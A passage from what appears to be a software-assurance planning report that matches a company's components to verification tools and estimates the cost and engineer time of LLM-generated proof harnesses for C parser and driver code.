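| Server in Rust | 900 | Crashes and wrong results | Weekly | The compiler, tests, and Kani for `unsafe` blocks and size calculations |
| Compression code moving from C to Rust | 25 | The new version behaves differently | Once | A check of the original for undefined behaviour, then an equivalence check |
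| Dashboard in TypeScript | 2,000 | Display errors | Daily | Strict type checking, Semgrep and tests |

At AutoSOUP's averages, harnesses for the 340 parser and driver functions would cost about $1,000 in language-model fees and take about 740 hours of running time, which the company could spread over many machines. If an engineer spends 15 minutes reviewing the assumptions in each harness, the review would take 85 hours. The contracts for the WP proofs might take another two weeks, as they did for each Scania module. Checking the C code would therefore take about a month of one engineer's time, which costs far more than the language-model fees.

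The company should review this allocation when the risk changes. For instance, if the dashboard starts decoding sensor messages in the browser, that code will handle untrusted input and need stronger checks than the rest of the dashboard. If the company plans to replace a driver within a few months, it can probably skip the harnesses for it.
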